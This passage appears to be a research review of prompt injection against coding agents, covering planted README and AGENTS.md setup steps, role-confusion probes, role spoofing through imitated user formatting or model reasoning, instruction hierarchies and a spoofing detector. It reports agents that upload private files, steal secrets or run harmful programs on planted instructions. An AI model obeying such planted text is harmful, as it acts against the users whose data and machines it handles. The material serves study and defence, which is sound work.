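Planted text also works better when it fits the agent's task. Kao and colleagues put their steps among other setup steps, where an agent setting up a project expects to find things to run. In the replay, gpt-5.6-luna followed four of the eight attacks meant to forge a verdict, four of the 19 meant to steal secrets, and none of the 16 meant to get a side job done. An agent that sorts issues will apply some label anyway, so an attacker forging a verdict only has to change which one. These numbers are small, and 11 of the 16 side jobs were copies of one issue, so the ordering is suggestive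 at best, though it agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that the most open requests are the easiest to attack.

The effects of visibility and fit are hard to separate, because a step that looks like normal setup both fits the task and hides the harm. The comparison between emailing a file and uploading it comes closest to separating them, because the file and the setting stay the same. But sending email is also more unusual during an installation than running a command, so the agent may have been reacting to either visibility or fit.

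### What an explanation has to account for

Some of Kao and colleagues' results count against the simplest explanation, that models can't tell a planted instruction from a legitimate one, although they say roughly this themselves. They asked several models, in a one-line prompt, whether a given README was safe. GPT-4o flagged 90% of the poisoned files and none of the clean ones. Yet GPT-4o, like the other three models, called a data-leaking function in at least 46% of trials when it had a task to do in the simulation. A failure to notice could explain a good deal of the behavior of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the 85%, which flagged only 30% of the poisoned files. GPT-4o's detection rate also dropped to 30% when the instruction was in a linked document.

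The census contains a more recent example, which Nakibly and Babo don't remark on. The first model to screen the hidden text, gpt-5.6-luna, must have flagged all 43 items on the final list, because an item could reach the list only if that model had flagged it. When the same model later acted as an agent sorting issues, it pointed out the injection in three of the 43 and carried out 8 of the attacks. The comparison overstates how well it detects attacks, because the screening prompt told it to flag anything doubtful and any attack it missed would be absent from the list. Even so, as an agent it followed some of the same texts it had flagged when asked to look for attacks.

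Agents are most likely to obey a planted instruction when it reads like the next step of the work they are already doing, and the same model may well object to that instruction if someone asks it whether the text is safe. Blind obedience to commands doesn't explain this pattern either. It would explain why direct orders worked better than suggestions in the README experiment, but an agent that obeyed every command would have emailed the private file as readily as it uploaded it, and the larger models in the replay would not have ignored dozens of explicit orders.

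## Can a language model tell where a piece of text came from?

A language model can only partly tell where a piece of text came from. Every message reaches the model with a role label, but the model's internal record of who is speaking also depends on how the text reads, and it often follows the wording when the two conflict. An agent that ignores many explicit orders might therefore still obey one that reads as though the user wrote it. The evidence for this is good when an attacker imitates the user, but much weaker for an ordinary-looking setup step, which an agent can follow without mistaking it for the user's words.

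### What instruction tuning rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, and at that stage it is not an assistant. Ye and colleagues point out that it might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because another sum is a plausible continuation. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on many conversations in which an assistant does what someone asks, making similar replies more likely. The model learns to respond to a request in its input by carrying it out.

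Chat training gives the model a lot of practice at acting on requests but little at deciding whose requests to act on. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) trace the weakness partly to this training, since a chatbot's instructions can appear anywhere in its input. Developers also normally compute the training signal on the model's own output, not the user's messages. That signal doesn't directly train the model to identify who wrote the rest of the input, so it learns to use role labels only as far as they help it predict the reply.

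In ordinary conversations the labels add little, because the wording already gives the speaker away. Short requests mostly come from users, and blocks of structured data mostly come from tools. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, show how a model could exploit this. Let Dᵤ(x) be the frequency of token x in user messages and Dₜ(x) its frequency in tool output. The score

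ℓ(x) = log( Dᵤ(x) / Dₜ(x) )

is positive for tokens more typical of users and negative for tokens more typical of tools. Averaged over enough of a message, it usually identifies the speaker without any label. It also gives the wrong answer for any tool output that an attacker has written in a user's style.

To see which method training produces, Edelman and colleagues trained tiny two-layer models on artificial conversations. Each role drew its tokens from its own distribution, and special tokens marked where messages began and ended. After a stage meant to stand in for instruction tuning, the models identified the speaker almost perfectly in clean conversations. They failed when a tool message contained tokens typical of a user, because they attended almost entirely to nearby content rather than to the markers. The paper proves that a two-layer model can track roles from the genuine markers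 alone, which would be a better rule. But in clean training data the content and the markers always agree, so a model that uses only the content does just as well.

The experiment shows that ordinary instruction tuning can produce this fault even when every label in the training data is correct, though the toy model it used is very different from Codex.

### Scoring separation by behaviour

Zverev and colleagues proposed the first formal measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. They divide the input into an instruction part and a data part. A task s goes in the first and some material d in the second. They then add a stray instruction x to one part or the other and compare the outputs of the model g:

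sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much the two distributions of outputs differ, and E averages over many examples. A model that behaves the same wherever x appears scores zero.

Because nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, the researchers built a dataset of 9,160 items in which the presence of a particular word in the reply shows what the model did. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains "murder", the model answered the question instead of classifying the passage. The practical score uses only the items where the word appears when the question is in the instruction part. It is the share of those items in which the word disappears when the question moves to the data part. No model they tested achieved high separation.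 Rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model either barely helped or made the model less useful.

That work covered single exchanges with models that developers have long since replaced. *ASIDE* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, argues that fine-tuning a standard model cannot enforce separation. It changes the architecture so that a word has a different internal representation in the instructions than in the data.

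*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports a larger test of conflicting instructions. It gave 14 downloadable models harmless instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as different naming styles for the same field. When a line from the user conflicted with a line in a tool result, roughly 53% to 79% of the replies that followed either line followed the user's, depending on the model and its settings. The models favoured the user, but much less consistently than a fixed ranking would require. At most 2.92% of replies that followed one instruction over the other mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a user would rarely find out about it.

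Cues unrelated to authority can affect which instruction a model follows. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models obeyed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages, by three percentage points on average. Models also take a stated source into account, but only partly. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that marking a misleading statement as untrusted roughly halved its effect on the models' scores for the correct action.

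These behavioural measures have two weaknesses for coding agents. Zverev and colleagues' score counts any instruction in the data as one to ignore, so an agent that runs a README's install command fails. Behaviour also doesn't show why a model acted on a piece of text. The model may have lost track of the text's source, or it may have registered the source correctly and given it too much authority, and researchers have to look inside the model to tell which.

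### Role probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict some property of the input. If a probe for roles is trained on real conversations, it could learn either the role label or the style of the text, because the two always occur together.

Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by putting identical text under different labels. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text, up to 1,024 tokens long, and made five versions of each, using the markers for system text, user text, the model's private reasoning, its final answer and tool output. This gave 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens. Because the words were the same in all five versions, the probe could learn only what the label does to the activations. They also added random filler to keep the passages at matching positions, so the probe couldn't use position to identify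 the label.

For a token t with activation vector hₜ, the probe assigns each role r the probability

P(r | hₜ) = exp(wᵣ · hₜ + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · hₜ + bₖ)

where training sets the weights w and b, and the sum runs over all the roles. This is standard multinomial logistic regression, fitted separately at each layer of the model. Ye and colleagues call P(user | hₜ) the token's "Userness" and P(tool | hₜ) its "Toolness". High Userness means that the activations at that token resemble the ones that user labels produced in the probe's training data.

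The first test of the probes used a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels in place, the probes scored the model's reasoning as reasoning at 85% on average. The average was 83% with every label removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside a user label. The probes had learned only the effect of labels, so the wording alone must produce nearly the same internal pattern as the label does.

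The experiment that bears on prompt injection used messages from 200 real conversations and four downloadable models. Ye and colleagues measured the users' messages under their correct label, and then with the whole conversation wrapped in a tool label, as if an agent had read it in a file:

| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Toolness, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
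| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

User-style text under a tool label still had a Userness of 76% to 88% (middle column). The label lowered Userness by 3 to 12 points, far too little to move the text into the tool category. If the label alone determined how the models classified the text, Userness would have fallen to about zero and Toolness would have risen to about 100%. The results were similar from the early layers of each model to the late ones.

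Position can mislead a model as well as wording. In gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues found that unlabelled text near the start of the input registered as system text, while a correctly labelled system prompt placed later registered as system text at only 5%. Edelman and colleagues asked other models directly whether a quoted snippet came from a tool. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitated formatting did. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite tendency. These differences between models are tentative because the answers varied with the wording of the question. They still suggest that Ye and colleagues' position, roughly that style decides, is too simple for the newest models.

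### Does confusion lead to obedience?

Ye and colleagues tested whether a model that misattributes an instruction to the user is more likely to follow it, using 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b. An agent with a command line had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send a private file to an outside server. The instruction's wording stayed the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates. Some templates attributed the instruction to the user, some to a tool, and some gave no source. The researchers measured the Userness of the instruction's own tokens, excluding the surrounding text, and grouped the trials by that measurement. The attack's success rate rose almost steadily, from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

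Since the request was identical in every trial, it can't have been more persuasive in some than in others. But a template that claims to speak for the user might work for reasons that have nothing to do with Userness. To check, Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that included the claimed role:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the template claims the user) − 0.64 (if it claims a tool)

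By this estimate, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 among templates that make the same claim. So the probe picks up something beyond the claim itself, before the model generates any tokens. In a separate set of attacks, planted text that resembled a model's own reasoning often bypassed that model's refusals, but it worked far less often after the researchers rewrote the same argument in a plain style.

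This is strong evidence that Userness and compliance are correlated, and the controlled templates make a causal link plausible. But a template could raise both by separate routes, so the evidence doesn't show that Userness itself causes compliance. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the internal representation directly and see whether compliance changes too.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this for conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, and a probe on its activations could predict which side would win with 97% accuracy. A classifier that knew only which instructions were in conflict and how they were phrased reached 80%, so the activations added less than the 97% suggests. The researchers then pushed the activations along various directions to make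 the model follow the system prompt more often. On a subset of conflicts, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the rate only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while a direction averaged from four separate probes raised it to 53%. A probe can therefore read a signal accurately without identifying what controls the behaviour. The researchers did not test tool output, so how far this finding applies to Userness is an open question.

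The 1,000 trials also have a narrow base. They all used one fairly small model, and the pages were Wikipedia articles, not repository files.

### Recognising an attack and perceiving its source

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist a planted instruction. It can recognise the instruction as a known kind of attack because it resembles examples from training, or it can perceive the source, registering that the text came from a tool and therefore has no authority of its own. Perception would work however the attacker phrased the request, even in new kinds of attack, where recognition fails. They argue that current models mostly rely on recognition, and cite earlier work in which human attackers, adapting as they went, almost always got past models that had near-perfect scores on standard tests.

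Edelman and colleagues provide newer evidence. They study role spoofing, in which planted text impersonates the user by imitating both the wording and the formatting of a user's message. They ran it on office tasks from AgentDojo and compared the results with a control in which the real user asked for the same thing:

| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when the text was planted |
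|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

The control matters because a model would decline many of the attacker's tasks no matter who asked. Compared with the control, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 followed the impostor about as often as they followed the user. The setup favored the attacker, who could insert any characters into a tool's output. AgentDojo normally reformats that output in a way that disrupts imitation. With the normal formatting restored, GPT-5.4 still carried out 49.6% of the planted tasks. Claude Opus 5 resisted until the researchers switched to another common format and adapted the attack.

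The same benchmark's older attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 at most 1% of the time. A model that could reliably tell where text came from would resist older and newer attacks about equally well, so the gap is hard to explain unless much of GPT-5.4's resistance comes from recognizing familiar attacks.

A model that relies on recognition will probably run the planted command in the setup example, because it looks like thousands of harmless commands and unlike any familiar attack. Such a model should also refuse some planted instructions and follow others, depending on which actions it was trained to treat as dangerous. That fits the README experiment of Kao and colleagues, in which the agent usually refused to email a private file but usually agreed to upload it.

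Knowing the source of every piece of text would protect a model from an attacker who pretends to be the user, but it would not help the model tell the planted command from the README's real setup steps, because both are tool output. Ye and colleagues describe a model that perceives roles correctly as one that ignores any command in tool output. Such a model could not follow the real setup steps either.

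### A detector for spoofed roles

Unlike the model, the harness always has a record of which text came from a tool. Edelman and colleagues used this record to build a defence. If the model's activations show that it represents part of a tool result as someone else's message, the harness can flag the mismatch.

The first method was to ask the model who had sent a given passage. This worked well until the planted text included an instruction about how to answer. With that instruction present, Gemma 4 31B identified almost none of the spoofed passages and Qwen3.5-27B only a quarter.

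Role probes don't depend on the model's answers. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on whole conversations that had correct labels but random tokens in place of words, and that included no attacks. In testing, the probes could flag more than 99% of the attacks that had fooled the model at least once, with no false alarms. They outperformed both probes trained on real attacks and the best of more than 100 probes built with a method that Ye and colleagues designed for studying models rather than for catching attackers.

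More training is an alternative, but in these experiments it corrected the models' reliance on only one cue at a time. When Edelman and colleagues trained their toy models to resist misleading content, the models switched to relying on formatting and could not tell real markers from imitations. Similarly, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content gave it perfect scores on new examples of that kind, but it still failed every test that imitated its own message format. Training against imitated formatting did not help it resist misleading content.

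The detector catches only impersonation, a limit its inventors acknowledge. If a planted setup step reads as documentation, the probe would classify it as documentation and find no mismatch to flag. Repositories may also cause false alarms, because many of them contain saved conversations, sample prompts and other text that looks like a user's message. The harmless conversations in the tests involved office tasks and general tool use, so they don't show how often this would happen.

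### Does a README have to sound like the user?

The text that Ye and colleagues tested under tool labels was written by people chatting with an assistant. A README is different because it has headings, code blocks and sentences addressed to any reader. But some of those sentences are commands that a user might also write, such as "install the dependencies", so role confusion might well extend to documentation. It could explain why Kao and colleagues found that direct commands worked better than suggestions. A simpler explanation that fits equally well is that, in a document the user wants followed, a command is a required step and a suggestion is optional, whoever the agent thinks is speaking.

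Role confusion also poorly explains why planted steps telling the agent to upload a file worked much more often than steps telling it to email the file. If the agent obeyed because the text sounded like the user, both should have worked about equally often.

A bigger difficulty is that agents routinely run real installation steps from READMEs, and they need not mistake those steps for the user's words to do so. Whatever leads an agent to run the maintainers' commands can also lead it to run an attacker's. In Ye and colleagues' trials, the user wanted only a summary and had given the page no authority, so a planted command had little chance unless the model took it for the user's. That may be why planted commands almost never worked when their Userness was low. During setup, the README already has some authority, so a command planted there can work without being mistaken for the user's.

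To test how much role confusion contributes here, researchers could have an agent set up projects whose READMEs contain both planted and legitimate steps, measure the Userness of each step, and record which ones the agent runs. If it mostly runs the steps with high Userness and skips the others, role confusion affects documentation too. If it runs planted and legitimate steps alike while representing both as tool output, the problem is how much authority it gives to a file it has correctly identified. The second result seems more likely for setup tasks.

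## Where do repository files stand in the order of authority?

In principle, a README ranks lowest. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models that text returned by a tool has no authority of its own, so an agent should follow a README's instructions only if someone with authority wants them followed. Agent instruction files usually rank higher because the harness loads them under the user's label or one with more authority. Researchers call such a ranking of sources an instruction hierarchy. It determines which instructions a model should follow when they conflict, so it settles cases where a file contradicts the user. It helps much less with the planted command in the setup example, which contradicts nothing the user typed.

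### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI publishes its hierarchy, the "chain of command", in the Model Spec. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) lists six levels:

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Spec that nobody can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model, plus some defaults in the Spec |
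| User | The person using it, plus some defaults in the Spec |
| Guideline | Weak defaults that context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool output, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text in any message |

To apply the ranking, the model first collects candidate instructions from the Spec and from the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. Each candidate takes the level of the message or the part of the Spec that contains it. The model then drops any candidate that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level instruction, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. Text in a tool result is a candidate only if a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it.

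Quotation has the same effect as a tool label. Text in quotation marks, or in a data format such as JSON or XML, has no authority even in the user's own message. A README that the user pastes in quotation marks therefore has the same standing as one the agent opened. If the user forgets the quotation marks, the model should try to work out where the pasted text begins and ends, and treat it as quoted.

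A delegation can cover only part of a text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer gives the model a customer's written preferences and tells it to use them for style only. The preferences ask for a thank-you at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The model should add the thank-you and refuse the discount. The developer in this example stated the limit explicitly, but someone who types "set up this project" almost never does, so the agent has to infer which parts of the README the request covers.

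### Applying the rules to the setup README

OpenAI added guidance on this kind of inference in the same edition. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarified that models may treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The Spec gives the model four ways to respond to an instruction it finds there:

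- Ignore it if it is clearly unrelated to the task.
- Follow it if the user clearly intends it and the risk is low.
- Ask the user if it might be intended but could have serious side effects.
- Otherwise, act on a best guess and state the assumption prominently in the final answer.

The maintainers' two commands in the setup example fit the second case. The planted command seems to fit the third, because it appears among the setup steps and runs a program from outside the project. An agent that followed the guidance exactly would stop and ask about it.

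But many legitimate READMEs contain the same kind of command, so the agent would stop to ask about those too. In the same document, OpenAI warns that requiring confirmation for trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. The agent has to decide which commands are risky enough to justify an interruption, and much of its evidence is text the attacker may have written.

OpenAI also tells the model to consider where a file came from and how much the user is likely to know about its contents. An AGENTS.md file in the current folder probably deserves more trust than a text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. This is sensible advice, but a familiar filename in the current folder is weak evidence that a file can be trusted. Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder, and an agent started there would have seen a familiar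 filename in its current folder.

Another of OpenAI's examples shows that even explicit delegation has limits. A user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has changed them to include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. The model should point out these instructions and ask the user to confirm them before it changes anything.

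This response is right, but the case is easy because hardly any IT department would ask for either change. A README step that looks like thousands of harmless ones is more difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that many of the examples in the newest edition have overdetermined answers, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases.

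### The October 2026 edition

OpenAI released that edition on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The new edition also has a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

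OpenAI has moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the root level to the user level. This affects text with delegated authority, because the 2025 guidance directs the model to consult that principle when deciding which instructions in tool output to follow. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, so a user could now tell an agent to disregard side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no functional difference given what users could already do.

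It could matter more for agent instruction files. If a harness loads a repository's file as a user message, a line telling the agent not to ask for confirmation has the same form as an instruction from the user. Models may or may not accept such a line as an override.

### Anthropic's looser ranking

Anthropic sets out its ranking in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. The parties whose instructions count are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users, roughly in that order of trust. He et al. describe the ranking as related to OpenAI's but explicitly non-strict. A higher party doesn't win every conflict, because users have some protections that operators can't remove.

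Documents, search results and tool output are outside this ranking, and Claude is supposed to treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude should not simply carry them out, but it can take their presence into account when deciding what the user needs. Under both companies' rules, the commands in the setup README have no authority of their own, and the reason to run them is the user's request.

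### Training models to follow the ranking

Writing down a hierarchy does not make a model follow it. According to He and colleagues, the training method comes from Wallace and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed teaching models to follow the more privileged instruction when instructions conflict. Model makers have since trained their models to do this.

He and colleagues argue that models also learn this by accident from ordinary training data. In most recorded conversations, the assistant does what the system prompt and the user ask, so a model that learns only the statistics of those conversations will associate the system and user labels with instructions to follow. They don't test this argument.

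It probably holds better for chatbots than for coding agents. Records of successful project setups show the agent opening a README and following it. A model trained on many such records would also learn that instructions in tool output are often worth following. The toy models of Edelman and colleagues are another reason for doubt, because training with correct labels did not make them rely on the labels.

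### Where six products put the files

Published rules refer to roles, but each harness decides which role a file gets. He and colleagues checked this for six coding agents by capturing the requests sent to the model, reading session histories and source code, and testing the harnesses directly. Since model makers use different message formats, they reduced the roles to three levels:

tool < user < system-effective

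The highest level covers everything a harness places above ordinary user messages, including developer messages. Text at this level can constrain the user's task, but it cannot necessarily override the harness's core system prompt.

An ordinary README that the agent opens enters at the tool level. The files that the harness loads automatically vary more:

| Harness | Version tested | Model | Instruction file | Level of that file |
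|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.210 | Claude Opus 4.8 | CLAUDE.md | User |
| Codex | 0.138.0 | GPT-5.5 | AGENTS.md | User |
| Gemini CLI | 0.50.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GEMINI.md | User |
| Qwen Code | 0.21.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | QWEN.md | System-effective |
| Kimi | 0.36.0 | Kimi 3 | AGENTS.md | System-effective |
| OpenCode | 1.18.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AGENTS.md | System-effective |

The same AGENTS.md file therefore has the same authority as the user in Codex and more authority than the user in Kimi and OpenCode. Suppose the file contains an instruction to run the full test suite after every change, and the user asks the agent to skip the tests this time. In Codex the file comes before the user's request, and under OpenAI's rules a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level, so the user's request takes precedence. If a harness loaded the file as a developer message,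 the file would take precedence under the same rules. He et al. caution that their three levels don't imply a strict policy of this kind at every company, so the models in the last three rows may well follow the user's request anyway.

Codex's placement of AGENTS.md also doesn't quite match OpenAI's own rules. The 2025 Spec discusses the file as a kind of tool output, whose authority comes from the user's request. But Codex delivers it in a user message, where plain text has authority without any delegation. The Spec partly allows for this, because OpenAI also treats the user role as a "catch-all" for other material that the model needs to see, so a user label doesn't guarantee that the user wrote or even read the text.

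A file's formal authority could also depend on formatting that the user never sees. Li and colleagues note that some harnesses wrap loaded text in their own markup. If that markup is XML, then under the Spec the contents would count as quoted text, which has no authority by default.

Li and colleagues studied twelve harnesses, including these six products, and found no uniform or transparent practice for assigning roles. Even the number of roles differs between model makers: OpenAI's models support five, while Anthropic's and Google's support four. Their formal description of a source of context has three parts:

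Sₖ = (sₖ, ρₖ, σₖ)

Here sₖ is the text, ρₖ is its role and σₖ is its scope, which is whether the harness uses it for all of a user's projects, one project or a single session. Role and scope affect a text's influence separately. A README that the agent opens has a low-ranking role and normally disappears when the session ends. An instruction file in the user's home folder may have only a user role, but it loads in every project. Ranking texts by role alone leaves out scope, although a harmful line that loads in every session could do more damage than a higher-ranked one that appears once.

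Placements can also change between releases. Li and colleagues examined older versions of several harnesses, including Claude Code 2.1.88, Codex 0.120.0 and a nightly build of Gemini CLI 0.39.0. They reported the weaknesses to the vendors, and those of Codex and Gemini CLI have since released new versions to reduce the threat. The table above describes particular versions and could soon be out of date.

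### Plainly harmful requests in a README

He and colleagues also measured how well the six agents resist a README at the tool level. Each agent had to configure and launch a simple to-do application. The README was written to make the agent also run a second program that would do one of 13 harmful things, such as stealing a key, deleting a database or opening the machine to remote control. The program was in readable, undisguised Python, so an agent that looked at it could see what it did.

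The researchers tried three existing styles of attack and allowed ten attempts for each. One presented the harmful program as a required security check. Another imitated the model's own reasoning, and the third imitated the formatting of a user message.

Claude Code, Codex and Kimi achieved none of the 13 objectives under any of the three approaches. Qwen Code and OpenCode each achieved one, in response to the supposed security check. Gemini CLI was much more vulnerable, achieving seven with the security check, four with the imitated reasoning and three with the imitated formatting.

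Some agents refused to run the program or asked the user to confirm, even when they didn't call the README an attack. Gemini-based agents sometimes removed or changed the harmful code and then continued the setup. Imitation often made the attack less effective. Kimi, for example, identified the fake message markers as the attack mechanism. He et al. write that every model recognised the imitated reasoning as an injection and rejected it, which is hard to reconcile with the four successes they record for Gemini CLI.

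These results are encouraging for the three agents that scored zero, but they cover only attacks whose harm was visible. The researchers kept the code readable to rule out failures to recognise malicious content. An attacker has no reason to leave the harm visible. The repository that Mozilla's 0DIN team built, for instance, contained nothing obviously malicious. A score of 0 out of 13 shows that an agent won't run an obviously harmful program on a README's instructions, but it is weak evidence that the agent would refuse a command whose harm is hidden.

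### Do labels or wording matter more?

In experiments by He and colleagues, an agent refused a request when it appeared as file content but carried it out when it was labelled as the user's, which suggests that labels are powerful. Ye and colleagues found that a tool label barely changed how models represented text that sounded like a user, which suggests that labels are weak.

The results differ partly because Ye and colleagues' probes read the model's internal activity, while He and colleagues observed what agents did. A model may represent a passage as user-like and still refuse to follow it because the action is harmful. Edelman and colleagues also measured behaviour and found that GPT-5.4 followed planted text disguised as the user's about as often as it followed the real user. But they used office tasks from AgentDojo, whereas an agent in He and colleagues' tests could see that it would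 be deleting a database. A cautious model should require more proof of permission for actions that look more dangerous.

The quality of the imitation matters too. He et al. tried published techniques that may well have been in newer models' training data. Edelman et al. had to adapt theirs to get past Claude Opus 5 in AgentDojo's normal formatting. A failed impersonation may therefore show only that the model recognised a known technique.

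A message with a genuine user label also has the right format and position, and nothing around it suggests a forgery. Text in a README can copy the user's tone but usually gets some of these other cues wrong. The model probably uses both labels and wording to judge who is speaking, so a real user message, in which all the cues agree, is more convincing than an imitation. The comparison by He and colleagues can't show how much the label contributes on its own, because the text around the request also changed. To measure that, researchers would have to change the label and keep every other token the same.

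Models give labels at least some weight, so it matters which label a harness puts on a file. Kimi, for example, loads AGENTS.md at a higher level than Codex does. A harness that puts a stranger's text under a strong label gives the stranger some of that label's authority, and the model has no independent record to check the label against.

### How reliably do models follow the ranking?

OpenAI measured overall compliance with its Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also reports that its models have improved at respecting the chain of command. But these tests also cover personality, tone and other behavior, so the percentages don't measure how a model treats a README.

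In tests, models follow the hierarchy inconsistently. He and colleagues cite two benchmarks. IHEval found that models performed worse when instructions at different levels conflicted, and Control Illusion found that explicitly separating the roles was often not enough to make models respect them. The downloadable models that Laddha and colleagues tested were also inconsistent when a line from the user conflicted with a tool result.

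Real agents also have more kinds of sources than these tests usually include. A coding agent may have to weigh its maker's rules, a company's settings, a project's instruction file, the user's request, a README and a comment from a stranger. The Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy benchmark tests agents with more sources and more levels of authority. Codex currently puts a project's instruction file and the user's own words under the same label. Extra levels could separate those two, but they would not separate the three commands in the setup README, because all three come from the same file.

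A more basic limitation is that these tests mostly measure how models handle conflicting instructions, and the setup example contains no obvious conflict. The user asked the agent to set up the project, and the README lists a command as a setup step. A model that always favoured the user over a tool result would score perfectly on a test of conflicting instructions but could still run the planted command, because it appears to be part of what the user requested.

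The chain of command offers a partial answer. In an account of its approach, OpenAI explains that the framework also covers underspecified instructions, where an agent has to fill in details while controlling side effects in the real world. "Set up this project" is one such instruction. The planted command conflicts with the user's implied intent, since the user doesn't want to install malware, so the agent should reject it under the Spec. But the agent can conclude this only if it already knows or suspects that the command is malicious. To find out, it would have to examine the program or check where it came from, and knowing the README's rank doesn't help with either.

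## What authority do agents give to AGENTS.md and similar files?

Coding agents usually treat AGENTS.md as a source of instructions. In experiments, they ran the tools the file named and tested their work more often when it was present, but they did not follow everything in it. In the RedClaw-Bench tests, Codex carried out most of the attacker's instructions in AGENTS.md, while Claude Code carried out few of those in CLAUDE.md. The harness finds the file by its name and folder and loads it without checking who wrote it, so anyone who can put a file in the right place has a recognised way to instruct the agent.

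### The format and its rules

An AGENTS.md file is ordinary Markdown (text with simple marks for headings and lists) with no required fields. According to *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Codex used it first, and it later became an open format. The *AGENTS.md* website credits a joint effort by the developers of several coding tools, including Codex, Google's Jules, Cursor, Amp and Factory. The Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, now maintains the format. Researchers often study AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md together as "context files".

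The site reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, but this figure is rough. It links to a GitHub search that lists matching files, and one project can contain many. OpenAI's main repository had 88 at the time of writing. The figure is probably also out of date, since Lulla and colleagues had already quoted it in January 2026.

A large repository can hold many programs, each with its own rules, so a project may need several AGENTS.md files. Under the site's rules, the file closest to the edited file takes precedence, and "explicit user chat prompts override everything". Suppose the top-level file requires the full test suite after every change, while a file in one package's folder requires only that package's tests. An agent editing the package should run only the package's tests, or none if the user asks it to skip testing.

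Nothing in the format enforces this order. A harness could load only the nearest file, or load several and rely on the model to follow the nearest when they conflict. The user's priority isn't guaranteed either, since Kimi and OpenCode load AGENTS.md at a higher level than the user's messages.

The rules also apply only when instructions conflict. If the planted command in the setup example were in AGENTS.md instead of the README, the model would see it without having to open the file, and no nearer file or user request would contradict it.

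### What the files contain

Besides commands and style rules, the site suggests including a project overview and security considerations. According to earlier research summarised by Lulla and colleagues, developers mostly write functional instructions about building, testing and implementation, rarely cover security or performance, and keep updating the files.

In one collection of tasks from 12 Python projects, *AGENTS.md* and similar files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words and averaged 641. Eight of the 12 projects included an overview of the code. The *AGENTS.md* in version 260.1 of systemd, a Linux system manager, was 42 lines long and included a request that maintainers add an instruction only after seeing an agent get that point wrong.

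Most of the text in AGENTS.md and similar files is harmless and much of it is useful, so an agent is usually right to give these files some authority. Commands for agents to run are also normal in these files, so a planted command is less conspicuous there than it would be in, say, a licence.

### Do agents follow ordinary instructions?

The collection of 12 projects comes from *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether context files help agents repair bugs and add features. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with two OpenAI models, and Qwen Code with a smaller Qwen model. They attempted 138 tasks from those 12 projects, whose developers had written context files, and 300 from the older SWE-bench Lite collection, whose projects had none. Each agent worked without a context file, with one generated by a coding agent, and with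 the developers' own file where there was one.

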